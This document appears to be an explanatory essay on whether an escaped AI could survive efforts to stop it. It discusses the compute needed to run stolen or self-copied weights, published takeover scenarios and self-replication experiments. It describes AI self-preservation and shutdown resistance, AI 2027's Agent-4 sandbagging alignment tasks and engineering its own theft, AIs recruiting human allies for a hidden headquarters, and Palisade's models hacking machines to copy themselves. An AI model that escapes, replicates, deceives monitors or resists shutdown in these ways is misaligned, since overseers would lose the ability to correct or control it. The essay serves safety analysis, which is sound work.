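# Could an Escaped AI Survive Human Attempts to Stop It?

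## What is an escaped AI, and what does it need to keep running?

An escaped AI is an AI system running on computers that its developer neither chose nor controls. A thief could copy it, an employee could leak it, or it could copy itself out, which is the case that gets the most attention. Whether people could then stop it is part of a larger subject, loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, names four systemic risks that need assessment, and that loss of control is one of them.

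Escape and loss of control overlap, but either can happen without the other. Uuk and colleagues use a distinction between passive loss of control, where people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer follow them, and active loss of control, where a system works around or against oversight. Passive loss of control doesn't require an escape. A rogue AI is a system acting outside human control in ways that its developers and users did not intend, and it may never leave its developer's data centre. A stolen model that does what the thief tells it has escaped, but it isn't a rogue AI.

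### Training a model and running it

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. A long automatic process called training adjusts the weights until the program does well at predicting text and carrying out tasks. A trained model's weights are stored in one or more files, which can be copied like any others. Anyone with these files and suitable machines can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply the electricity and cooling they need.

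Training a model takes far more chips than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the number at 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model and only a few to run it. Part of the reason is that training needs more memory. To run a model, the chips have to hold the weights and some working data about the text at hand. To train it, they must also hold the next corrections to the weights, a record of earlier corrections, and intermediate results from throughout the network. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer from 华尔街见闻, puts the memory needed to train Kimi K3, a large model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at tens of terabytes (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes). The weights alone take about 5.6 terabytes at the precision common in training.

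Training needs so many chips mainly because of the amount of work involved. According to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a page of instructions for an earlier Moonshot model, one stage of that model's training covered about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which these systems read and write. vLLM is a free program for running large models, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that K3 writes 118 tokens a second for a single user in the basic configuration. At that pace, 15 trillion tokens would take about 4,000 years. The comparison is crude, because chips read text much faster than they write it, but it helps explain why developers spread training over thousands of chips to finish in months.

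Because training an AI takes far more chips than running one, a government that wants to restrict training can watch a modest number of very large sites. To restrict inference, it would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy, which Barnett considers substantially harder. The same gap means that a developer's own machines could run many copies. At eight chips per copy, 10,000 chips could run 1,250.

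### One copy against a million

The leading American developers don't publish the size of their best models, so a worked example has to use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. (Read literally, the definition of an escaped AI covers every downloaded copy of such a model. People don't usually talk that way while somebody is running it for ordinary purposes, but a model like this has no developer's fence to get past.)

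Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the model ranked first among open-weight models, and thirteenth among all models, on a leaderboard based on real users' sessions. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the hardware needs that outsiders have worked out for K3 should roughly apply to it too.

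At four bits (half a byte) each, 2.8 trillion numbers take up 1.4 terabytes. The K3 files that the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded totaled 1.56 terabytes. Earlier in 2026, Barnett estimated about 1 terabyte for the top open models, a figure that is already out of date. The K3 files still fit on a portable drive from an electronics shop.

Running the model is harder than storing it, because the chips need the weights in their own fast memory. K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts. It uses only 16 of them for each token, but the next token may need a different 16, so all of them have to be loaded. vLLM recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and says the model barely fits on one eight-chip machine. With the slightly older B200, the minimum is 16 chips. Hyperstack ran one copy on 32 of the older H100 chips, at $64 an hour. Moonshot itself recommends 64 chips or more, presumably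 for companies serving many customers. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the columnist 快刀青衣 (2026) estimated that 64 top chips would cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can deliver.

One copy needs between eight and 32 chips, and at Hyperstack's price it costs about $560,000 a year to run around the clock, which a small company can afford. A million separate copies would need at least eight million of the newest chips. At 0.7 kilowatts per chip, the figure implied by 快刀青衣's estimate, eight million chips would draw 5.6 gigawatts, about the output of five or six large nuclear reactors. The total would be higher, because the newest chips draw more than 0.7 kilowatts each and this figure leaves out cooling. Running a million copies on rented H100s would cost about $560 billion a year. Whatever machines the copies ran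 on, either someone would be paying for them or their owners would notice the loss.

A million simultaneous tasks need far fewer than a million loaded copies, though, because one loaded copy can work on many tasks at once. Much of what vLLM describes is engineering to make this efficient. Survival probably depends more on how many separate places run a copy than on the number of tasks or copies, since people would have to find each place.

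It isn't clear whether these requirements will rise or fall. The earlier Kimi K2.6 ran on four B300 chips, and K3 needs twice as many. But Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 every year. If that also lets smaller models catch up with today's large ones, a system as capable as K3.1 Pro will need less hardware over time, even as the best models need more.

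The K3 example also suggests that the gap between training and running may be smaller than the thousandfold or more that Barnett's figures imply. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many chips trained K3, but 华尔街见闻 infers that the company had several thousand of the H100's generation, or the equivalent. That would be one or two hundred times the 32 H100s that ran one copy, which is still a very large gap.

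### What a surviving system needs

An escaped AI that goes on operating for any length of time needs all of the following:

- A copy of its weights, and software to run them. A stored copy that nobody is running uses no chips and next to no electricity. This is why people who write about the subject separate containment (stopping an AI from spreading or acting) from eradication (removing every copy). Switching off every running copy would achieve containment, at least for a while, and would leave any forgotten drive untouched.
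- Enough chips in one place. The chips that share a copy exchange data constantly, and vLLM lists network bandwidth as a bottleneck even for professional operators, so a copy stretched across distant machines pays for it in speed.
- Electricity for those chips. A power cut halts a running copy but doesn't erase the file.
- Connections. With no network link a model can go on calculating, but it can't affect anything outside the room or stay in touch with other copies.
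- Money, or access to machines that somebody else pays for.
- In the long run, maintenance. Chips fail, and power stations need fuel and staff. While people keep the economy going, an escaped AI gets all this for nothing. It would need self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems and machines to keep themselves powered, repaired and supplied without people, only if people stopped.

The weights cost almost nothing to store, the chips to run one copy cost as much as a few salaries, and nobody has ever run the last requirement without a large human workforce.

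### Why an AI might resist shutdown

A system that can keep running also needs a reason to do so, and the usual argument is that almost any goal provides one. A system can't work on its task once it has stopped, so one that plans ahead towards a goal will tend to avoid shutdown, and for similar reasons to gather resources and resist interference. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it doesn't depend on fear or a survival instinct. The main doubt is whether real systems pursue goals as steadily and with as much foresight as the argument requires. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties linked to loss of control, and judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". There were only a few positive results, from narrow and artificial tests of models available up to mid-2025. The label describes the quality of the evidence and isn't an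 estimate of probability. They add that their review doesn't count against the theory, since the behaviour might appear only in more capable systems. That is a fair point, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, which a sceptic may hold against it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, observe that models now more often tell a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

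### Three cases that people confuse

In news reports and arguments about escaped AI, people often conflate three situations that call for quite different responses: a test system that briefly reaches the internet, a copy that persists somewhere, and a globally distributed system that threatens governments.

When a system under test reaches the internet, its weights have usually not moved. The model still runs on its developer's chips and sends commands out from there. It may be a rogue AI for the moment, but it hasn't escaped, and the developer can end the episode by stopping the program. Local remedies include cutting network access during tests and monitoring what the model does. For a model that could cause or lead to a catastrophe, Barnett would have the authorities monitor all of the developer's inference and watch for signs that the weights were leaving. He doubts that a government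 could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted such a model. Training scatters copies over many chips and saves numerous earlier versions, an attacker might extract weights from the hardware, and the developer may well want to keep a copy and could do so more easily than anyone else.

With a persistent copy, by contrast, the weights sit on outside machines and are run by a thief, someone who downloaded them, or the system itself. If the system set up the copy on its own, this is called autonomous replication. The two studies of it that Uuk and colleagues reviewed pointed in opposite directions. The countermeasures mostly concern hardware: tracking chips, gathering them into monitored data centres, building location checks into new chips, and steering small buyers towards rented computing. If only a few people have the weights, Barnett thinks the authorities might still step in before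 they spread. Once the weights are public and the model fits on an unmonitored cluster, he considers it effectively impossible to stop people running it. Going by the figures for K3, a single eight-chip machine is enough to run that model.

But an AI that can keep running isn't necessarily dangerous. Barnett allows that some self-copying systems could spread widely while remaining far from able to do large-scale harm. Uuk and colleagues report a scale from earlier work that grades loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. The three grades are deviation (mild and easily interrupted), bounded loss of control (severe but interruptible) and strict loss of control (severe and lasting). None of them covers a copy that runs for years and does very little, though an early escape may well take that form.

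Most writing about catastrophe concerns the globally distributed system. It runs in many countries, replaces the copies it loses, and can do serious damage to governments that move against it. Extreme measures come up only for this kind of system. Barnett cites a 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, that explores shutting down the global internet or using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics. Barnett thinks even these measures might fail, for instance because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

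Using either against a single machine in a rented rack would make no sense, since it would do far more damage to everyone else than the copy was likely to do. "Just unplug it" is good advice for a system under test but useless against one that runs in forty countries. Evidence from one case also doesn't transfer easily to another. A test system that gets onto the internet has shown that it can pass one barrier, while its developer still pays for the chips and the electricity. A global system would have to find both for itself, many times over, while people were trying to take them away.

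## What do the published scenarios say would happen?

Nobody has seen an AI go from one stray copy to a system that governments can't defeat, so writers have used scenarios to describe step by step how it might happen. Four come up often. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the oldest in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumes that AI systems try to overthrow humanity and asks only whether they could. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story with two endings, and in one of them nearly everyone dies. The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, follows an AI called Sable.

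The published scenarios differ on how intelligent the AI has to be, and even on whether it would try to escape.

### How capable the AI has to be

The AI in Bostrom's scenario is far more capable than humans. In Karnofsky's summary, it has "cognitive superpowers": it can redesign itself, break into software all over the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly and invent weapons that no army can match. It also plans well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. During a stage Bostrom calls covert preparation, it behaves well while it builds up the means to take over, and people learn its goal too late to stop it.

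If such a system existed, it would presumably survive attempts to stop it, because the scenario assumes it can tell which attempts would work. This assumption makes the scenario hard to argue with but not very informative, and it gives readers who doubt that anything could be that clever no reason to keep reading.

Karnofsky wrote for that reader. His AI can do roughly what a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and no more. The danger comes from how many copies there would be. He takes his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, and how much to run it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Karnofsky supposes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 FLOP to train, and needs 10^14 FLOP per second to run. Dividing one by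 the other gives the running time that the training effort would have paid for:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

This is a total, so the size of the population depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the developer's machines could afterwards run about 300 million copies at once. If it took three months, the machines must be four times as fast and could run over a billion. Karnofsky uses a figure of several hundred million copies running for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the American armed forces including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He treats it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to run more copies on the same chips.

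How much weight can the figure bear? Karnofsky set the running cost at a tenth of the report's central estimate. Putting the central estimate back, and changing nothing else, cuts the population to about 30 million. He points out that using the central estimates throughout would make it larger than his own figure, because the training cost would rise by even more. But the sum also works in the other direction. The population is a ratio, so an AI that is cheap to train leaves behind fewer machines to run it on. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-1 takes 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train, 250 times less than Karnofsky's figure. If a human-level system came that cheaply and still needed 10^14 FLOP per second, its training machines could run about 1.3 million copies for a year. That's the workforce of a very large company, and a long way from a rival civilisation. (The developer might of course own many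 more chips than it used for training.)

The story's own headcounts are closer to Karnofsky's. By June 2027 its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. All of its computing power would run about four million copies. The AI workers in the story think 30 times as fast as people in March and 50 times as fast by September, so four million of them would amount to between 125 and 210 million people working at human speed. Agreement between two sets of guesses isn't strong evidence, but Karnofsky's number doesn't seem to be just a product of one report's method.

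His calculation counts operations but leaves out memory, which limits how many copies the chips can hold, as with Kimi K3. It therefore overstates the total.

*AI 2027* is more cautious than its reputation suggests about how much a large AI workforce could get done. When OpenBrain first runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, they match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but the company's algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of only four. The copies spend their time waiting for experiments, and extra programming labour brings diminishing returns. AIs trying to overpower people would also face bottlenecks, probably worse ones, since factories are slower than experiments on chips. Karnofsky would answer that humans have the same bottlenecks. He compares the AIs to a planet of skilled people, as numerous as we are and multiplying quickly, who set out to bring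 down civilisation over the internet. Most of us would find that alarming even if we couldn't say what they would do first.

The AIs in the other two scenarios fall between Karnofsky's and Bostrom's in ability. *AI 2027* describes a series of increasingly capable AIs: one that outdoes the best human programmers in March 2027, one that outdoes the best human AI researchers by late summer, and in December a superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every mental task. The superintelligence carries out the takeover, but a weaker model makes it possible.

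Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also meant to be closer to existing systems than Bostrom's AI. SuperSummary's study guide to the book introduces Sable as an advanced reasoning model from a company called Galvanic. It has a human-like long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on. AI in Context, a video channel that retold the story, explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it left out the memory for simplicity, and adds that more capable versions of present technology might be enough to get us into trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, a page on the book's website, that they kept Sable relatively unintelligent for as long as they could. They think the eventual danger comes from a superhuman mind, but they didn't want the plot to depend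 on having one from the start.

### Whether it leaves the company

After Sable escapes, it has an unusually direct reason to gather computing power. It works better on more machines, so extra computing power would make it smarter as well as help it survive. The authors consider the outcome settled by then, because they put the point of no return earlier, when Galvanic sees warning signs and carries on.

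Karnofsky describes two versions. In the first, companies run hundreds of millions of AIs because it is profitable, and put them to work throughout the economy, perhaps in control of robots and weapons. The AIs mostly behave well, but most of their servers are in a few places, which people could shut down or attack if the AIs' intentions became obvious. So the AIs need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and build equipment without interference. Its owners on paper would be human allies, recruited by the AIs with lies, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. Alternatively, the AIs could stay where they are and use a company's own data centre as the headquarters, while its managers think everything is going well.

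The second version responds to the suggestion that people build very few such systems. Karnofsky argues that the world would then be full of computing power that nobody was using for human-level AI, or, in the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One system that got loose could start with a few copies and a few human helpers, earn money, and grow with little competition for hardware. This plot is the closest of all to the popular picture of an escaped AI. It also depends the most on things that people can check, such as whether a small number of copies could earn enough to keep running and stay hidden.

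*AI 2027* describes almost the opposite. In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that its model Agent-2, if it somehow got out, might be able to survive and copy itself without help. The tests show this ability but no wish to use it, and how well the model would do as the weeks went by is "unknown and in doubt". A month later Chinese spies steal the weights, so a copy does leave the company, but through theft rather than escape, and it then works for the thieves.

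In AI 2027, the model that turns against its makers is Agent-4, which arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. It doesn't try to leave the data centre, because it has no reason to.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland explained why an AI might do better to stay inside its company than to escape. An AI that escapes might get caught. If it doesn't, it has to make do with whatever chips it can find, because the leading companies control most of the world's supply. It then falls behind the AIs inside those companies, which keep improving. If it tries to catch up by spreading, people become more likely to notice and unite against it. An AI that stays already has the company's chips, and can expect to gain influence over the company and then the government as both come to rely on its advice.

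The argument for staying is strong, but it applies only to an AI that the company trusts and that expects to shape its own replacement. Lifland conceded that an AI that couldn't shape its replacement might try to escape, since it would lose either way, and he thought this was perhaps the best case for escaping. An AI might also have reason to escape if several companies were about equally advanced. If a rival's AI was loyal to its makers and could show people that this one was disloyal, staying would be hopeless. But loyal AIs elsewhere could also help hunt down an escaped one, so he wasn't sure whether competition makes escape more or less attractive.

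From there, the AIs in the darker ending of *AI 2027* gain control mostly because people give them power, and they never have to steal chips. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 is so useful that the company, the government and the armed forces let it make more and more of their decisions. It directs robots to build factories that make more robots. The United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, but the agreement is really a deal between the two AIs, which had both turned against people. In 2030 the shared AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. It waited more than two years, Lifland explained, to be nearly certain that it could keep itself going without human workers.

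If events went like this, very little of what people usually propose against an escaped AI would help. The AI would be running on chips in known locations, kept on by their owners, with no hidden copies to find or foreign servers to seize. *AI 2027* describes loss of control without escape, so it isn't evidence that an escaped AI would survive. If anything, the reasons it gives for Agent-4 not escaping suggest that an escaped AI would struggle.

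### What people notice

Bostrom's covert preparation works only if people don't see it. In the three later scenarios they see quite a lot.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain, the company that built Agent-4, catches it three years before the scenario ends. The older Agent-3, which helps to monitor Agent-4, discovers that adding random noise to it improves its results on some alignment tasks (alignment means giving AI systems the goals their developers intend). Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Tools that look inside the network also show it thinking a lot about deception and takeover. The safety team writes a memo and asks to shelve the model, and somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. About a month before the discovery, officials and OpenBrain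 had agreed to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

Nobody uses it on Agent-4. The evidence against Agent-4 is all circumstantial, and the leading Chinese company is two months behind. A committee of officials and executives votes six to four to keep going. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, the researchers go back to a kind of model whose reasoning they can read, and the American AI turns out well. People are lucky even in that ending. Lifland said the team spent a while trying to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment within a few months, and couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

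Karnofsky also expects warnings, but only scattered incidents that don't make anyone give up AI. He compares them to the unrest before a civil war, when people can stay quiet for years and then start fighting as soon as they see a chance to win together. Once a headquarters exists, he thinks people might know about it and still hesitate, because it would be dangerous to attack and its full purpose would be unclear. In the Sable story, Galvanic ignores its warning signs.

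In the later scenarios, people can see the problem but fail to agree on stopping in time. That is an assumption about companies and governments more than about AI, and it needs separate evidence, which a story can't provide.

### How much a story can prove

The more detailed a scenario is, the less likely it is to come true. If a story has ten steps and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. With twenty steps, it is about 1 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this problem with their own story in *Resources for Part II*, another page on their book's website. They write that the story isn't a prediction, and that a particular path becomes very unlikely after only a few choices, even if each is plausible. Lifland makes much the same point about *AI 2027*. He and his coauthors made themselves choose a specific set of goals for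 their AI, and he recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the outcome can be easier to predict than the route. They wrote alternatives into Sable's story where they could, to suggest that it ends badly whichever way it goes. The arithmetic behind this is sound. If there were five routes to the same disaster, no two of which could happen together, and each had an 11 percent chance, the disaster would have a 55 percent chance. Finding a flaw in one route would lower that total by at most 11 percentage points.

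Lifland's second answer is about realism. If some extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one. But over the five years that *AI 2027* covers, the chance of at least one such event is about 84 percent, so a story with no surprises is unlikely, even if it looks sensible. He thinks the team probably included too few strange events.

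I find the first reply convincing only up to a point, because the routes aren't independent.

If every route requires the AI to withstand people's efforts to switch it off, the total probability can't be higher than the chance of that one step, however many routes there are. A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The second question concerns a step that all the routes share. More versions of Sable's story would answer the objection that one detail is far-fetched, but not the doubt that a takeover is possible at all.

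The other main objection is that the author decides what both sides do. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises it in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He notes that only one side in the story gets the powers that AI brings, and he thinks the biological attack would be far from certain to succeed if both sides had them. The story does look vulnerable here, because its people have cures for most diseases by 2029 but no working defence against a new one a year later.

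The outcome depends on humans having no capable AI on their side, which the scenario assumes. In the story, the AI that attacks also runs the medicine and the weapons, and its only serious rival has already made a deal with it. Karnofsky makes a similar assumption more openly. His premise is that AI systems consistently work together against people, and he argues that competing AIs won't keep each other in check if they share an interest in defeating us. That follows from his premise, but if the premise is wrong, many of the several hundred million AI copies might work on our side.

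*AI 2027* partly answers the criticism that a scenario's writers choose the moves for both the AI and the humans. Its team took comments from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies, governments and AIs. These players can make moves that a lone author wouldn't think of. But the team decided which moves to keep, and it admits that from late 2027 on it is guessing at the strategy of something cleverer than itself, like a weak chess player trying to predict a master's moves.

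### What the authors have changed since

The *AI 2027* team has publicly revisited its scenario several times, and most of its corrections concern dates. In November 2025 it added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication, and Lifland reports that it later moved to about 2030.

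The forecasts have since moved earlier again. They now centre on an "automated coder", an AI that programs so well that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the story, moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the team's estimates slightly earlier and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. These revised dates all assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

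The same revision checks parts of the plot against real events. The team thinks the story was right about early 2026, which it headed "Coding Automation", and about right on how far the best Chinese models trail the American ones. The story wrongly predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects into one national effort. It also gave OpenBrain better security than the team thinks the real leading companies have. The team considers the forecast of public concern about AI, as measured by one survey, its biggest miss.

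Two changes bear more directly on whether an AI would escape. The first is to the story's single dominant company. Lifland says the race was already tightening before the story came out, but that rewriting it would have been too much work. He now thinks a close race is more likely. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), written with the team's help, starts from a four-way race, and having more companies is enough to bring escape back into the plot. According to Lifland, an AI leaves its company by arranging its own theft and letting everyone believe that China stole it.

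The second is the ending. Lifland now puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50 percent, and says that many of the authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the story. Such a system could keep people alive using very few of its resources, and it might care about them slightly. He is much less hopeful that people would stay in control. He thinks that people in the story as written had already lost by the end of 2027, more than two years before anyone died.

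## Can AI systems copy themselves today?

AI systems can copy themselves today if somebody tells them to and the machines they have to enter are easy to break into. In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, published an experiment in which a model took over a machine, copied its own weights onto it and started a working copy, which then did the same to another machine. An escaped AI would also have to keep this up while people tried to remove it, and nobody has shown that a system can do that for weeks. There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI copying itself outside a test.

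Evidence that a model can copy itself doesn't show that it would try without being told to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the Palisade experiment, measured only the ability. The researchers told models to replicate and counted how often they succeeded. A model that can copy itself but never tries won't escape this way. But a criminal who wants a program that spreads by itself needs only a model with the ability, because the criminal can tell it to replicate.

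*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts something as a copy only if it is a complete, working replica, with the weights, the program code and the software they run on. The code matters because a language model on its own only produces text. A program often called a harness turns that text into commands and feeds the results back to the model, and the two together make an agent. Copying the weights without a harness would produce a model that can answer questions but can't do anything else.

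### What the earlier tests found

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication. AISI noted that earlier work had mostly covered parts of the process, such as copying weights between machines. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there for a long time. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models on them.

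Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when it faced only the hardest versions. The score is a "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only about 7 percent of the time would score above 50 percent (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). The models could start up rented cloud machines and extract weights where security was simple. They struggled with companies' identity checks on new customers and with setting up anything that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but that the ability could soon emerge.

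Another experiment from 2025 seemed to show the opposite. According to Air and colleagues, Pan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, direct access to a second machine, and it produced a working copy of itself in 70 percent of attempts.

These are the two replication studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed. Three of the reviewers separately scored each study on whether it measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its results would carry over to the real world. Both studies scored well on the first question and received a "proceed with caution" rating on the other two. One counted as weak evidence for the ability and the other as weak evidence against it, so replication is "speculative" under the review's rules.

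Like the review's other ratings, that word describes the state of the evidence and doesn't mean "unlikely". Here it means that two decent studies disagree. The review rated both loss of control as a whole and self-preservation "weakly plausible".

The two studies also disagree less than the label suggests. Pan and colleagues gave their model access to the second machine, whereas many of the RepliBench tasks were about getting access. It seems quite possible that models in 2025 could copy themselves to machines they already had access to, but had trouble getting that access on their own.

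Bengio and colleagues were no more alarmed in the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026. They wrote that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible, because agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They described a large gap between the laboratory results and a robust ability to persist. For replication, though, they relied on AISI's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, models that were about one and nearly two years old by then. Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025. The two reviews are therefore not independent evidence that replication is far off, because both rely on AISI's 2025 tests. Newer models have also replaced the ones they describe.

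### The Palisade experiment

Palisade combined the steps that earlier studies had tested separately. Most of its runs used two simulated machines on a private network. The agent started on one and had to gain control of the other, transfer the weights and the harness to it, start the model there and check that it answered. A run counted as a success only if the new copy responded to requests.

The open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model instead, because they run on their developers' computers and outside researchers have no access to their weights.

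| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
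| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out nine months after Claude Opus 4. With 36 counted runs for each model, the margins of error are wide, roughly 2 to 18 percent for Opus 4 and 65 to 90 percent for Opus 4.6, but the two ranges are far apart.

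The success rate rose from 6 percent with Opus 4 to 81 percent with Opus 4.6, and nearly all of the gain came from moving large files and installing software rather than from hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it moved the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.5 also gained control every time and moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but it produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. People pay AI agents to move files and install software, so a developer could hardly train that ability away without making its product worse.

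The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which is right for a measure of ability. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6's rate drops to 72 percent and GPT-5.4's to 15 percent. But refusals were erratic and depended partly on how the researchers described the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 percent of the time at the first machine, never at the second, and 78 percent at the third.

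Those three stages tested whether copies could make further copies. The team saved each successful target as the agent had left it, and used it as the starting point for an attack on a new one. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of runs at the first stage, 9 percent at the second, and 6 percent at the third. Multiplying these rates gives about a one in a thousand chance of getting through all three stages without a failure. This somewhat understates the danger, because a real agent could try again after failing, as long as nobody had noticed.

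Then the team tried it on real rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine, and nobody intervened after that. The model copied itself from one machine to the next, reaching all four in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and its last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. A single run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would succeed. If each of the three steps had the model's usual 33 percent chance of success, all three would succeed about 4 percent of the time.

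Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on one data-centre chip that rents for a dollar or two an hour. Even the larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, less than a tenth of Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. So the experiments show small models copying themselves and leading models installing small ones, but not a leading model copying itself. To do that, a leading model would first have to get its weights away from its developer and then find much more hardware, even for a single copy.

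### Were the tests too easy?

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their agents had a lot of help. They built the targets themselves, put one simple flaw in each, and added none of the monitoring or defensive software that a real company might use. They also stored login details where real websites rarely leave them. The agents knew the target's address, and the target always had suitable chips. Outside the experiment, an agent would have to find such machines, which Palisade expects to be the main bottleneck but didn't test.

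Outside experts made similar points when the study appeared. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Both took the direction of progress seriously. Watkins was more worried about criminals using such agents than about a model roaming the internet. He thought copying anything as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos was not currently feasible because it would need too many resources.

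AISI's tests of hacking ability have had the same weakness. AISI acknowledges that the simulated company networks it uses lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that the tests don't penalize an agent for setting off alerts.

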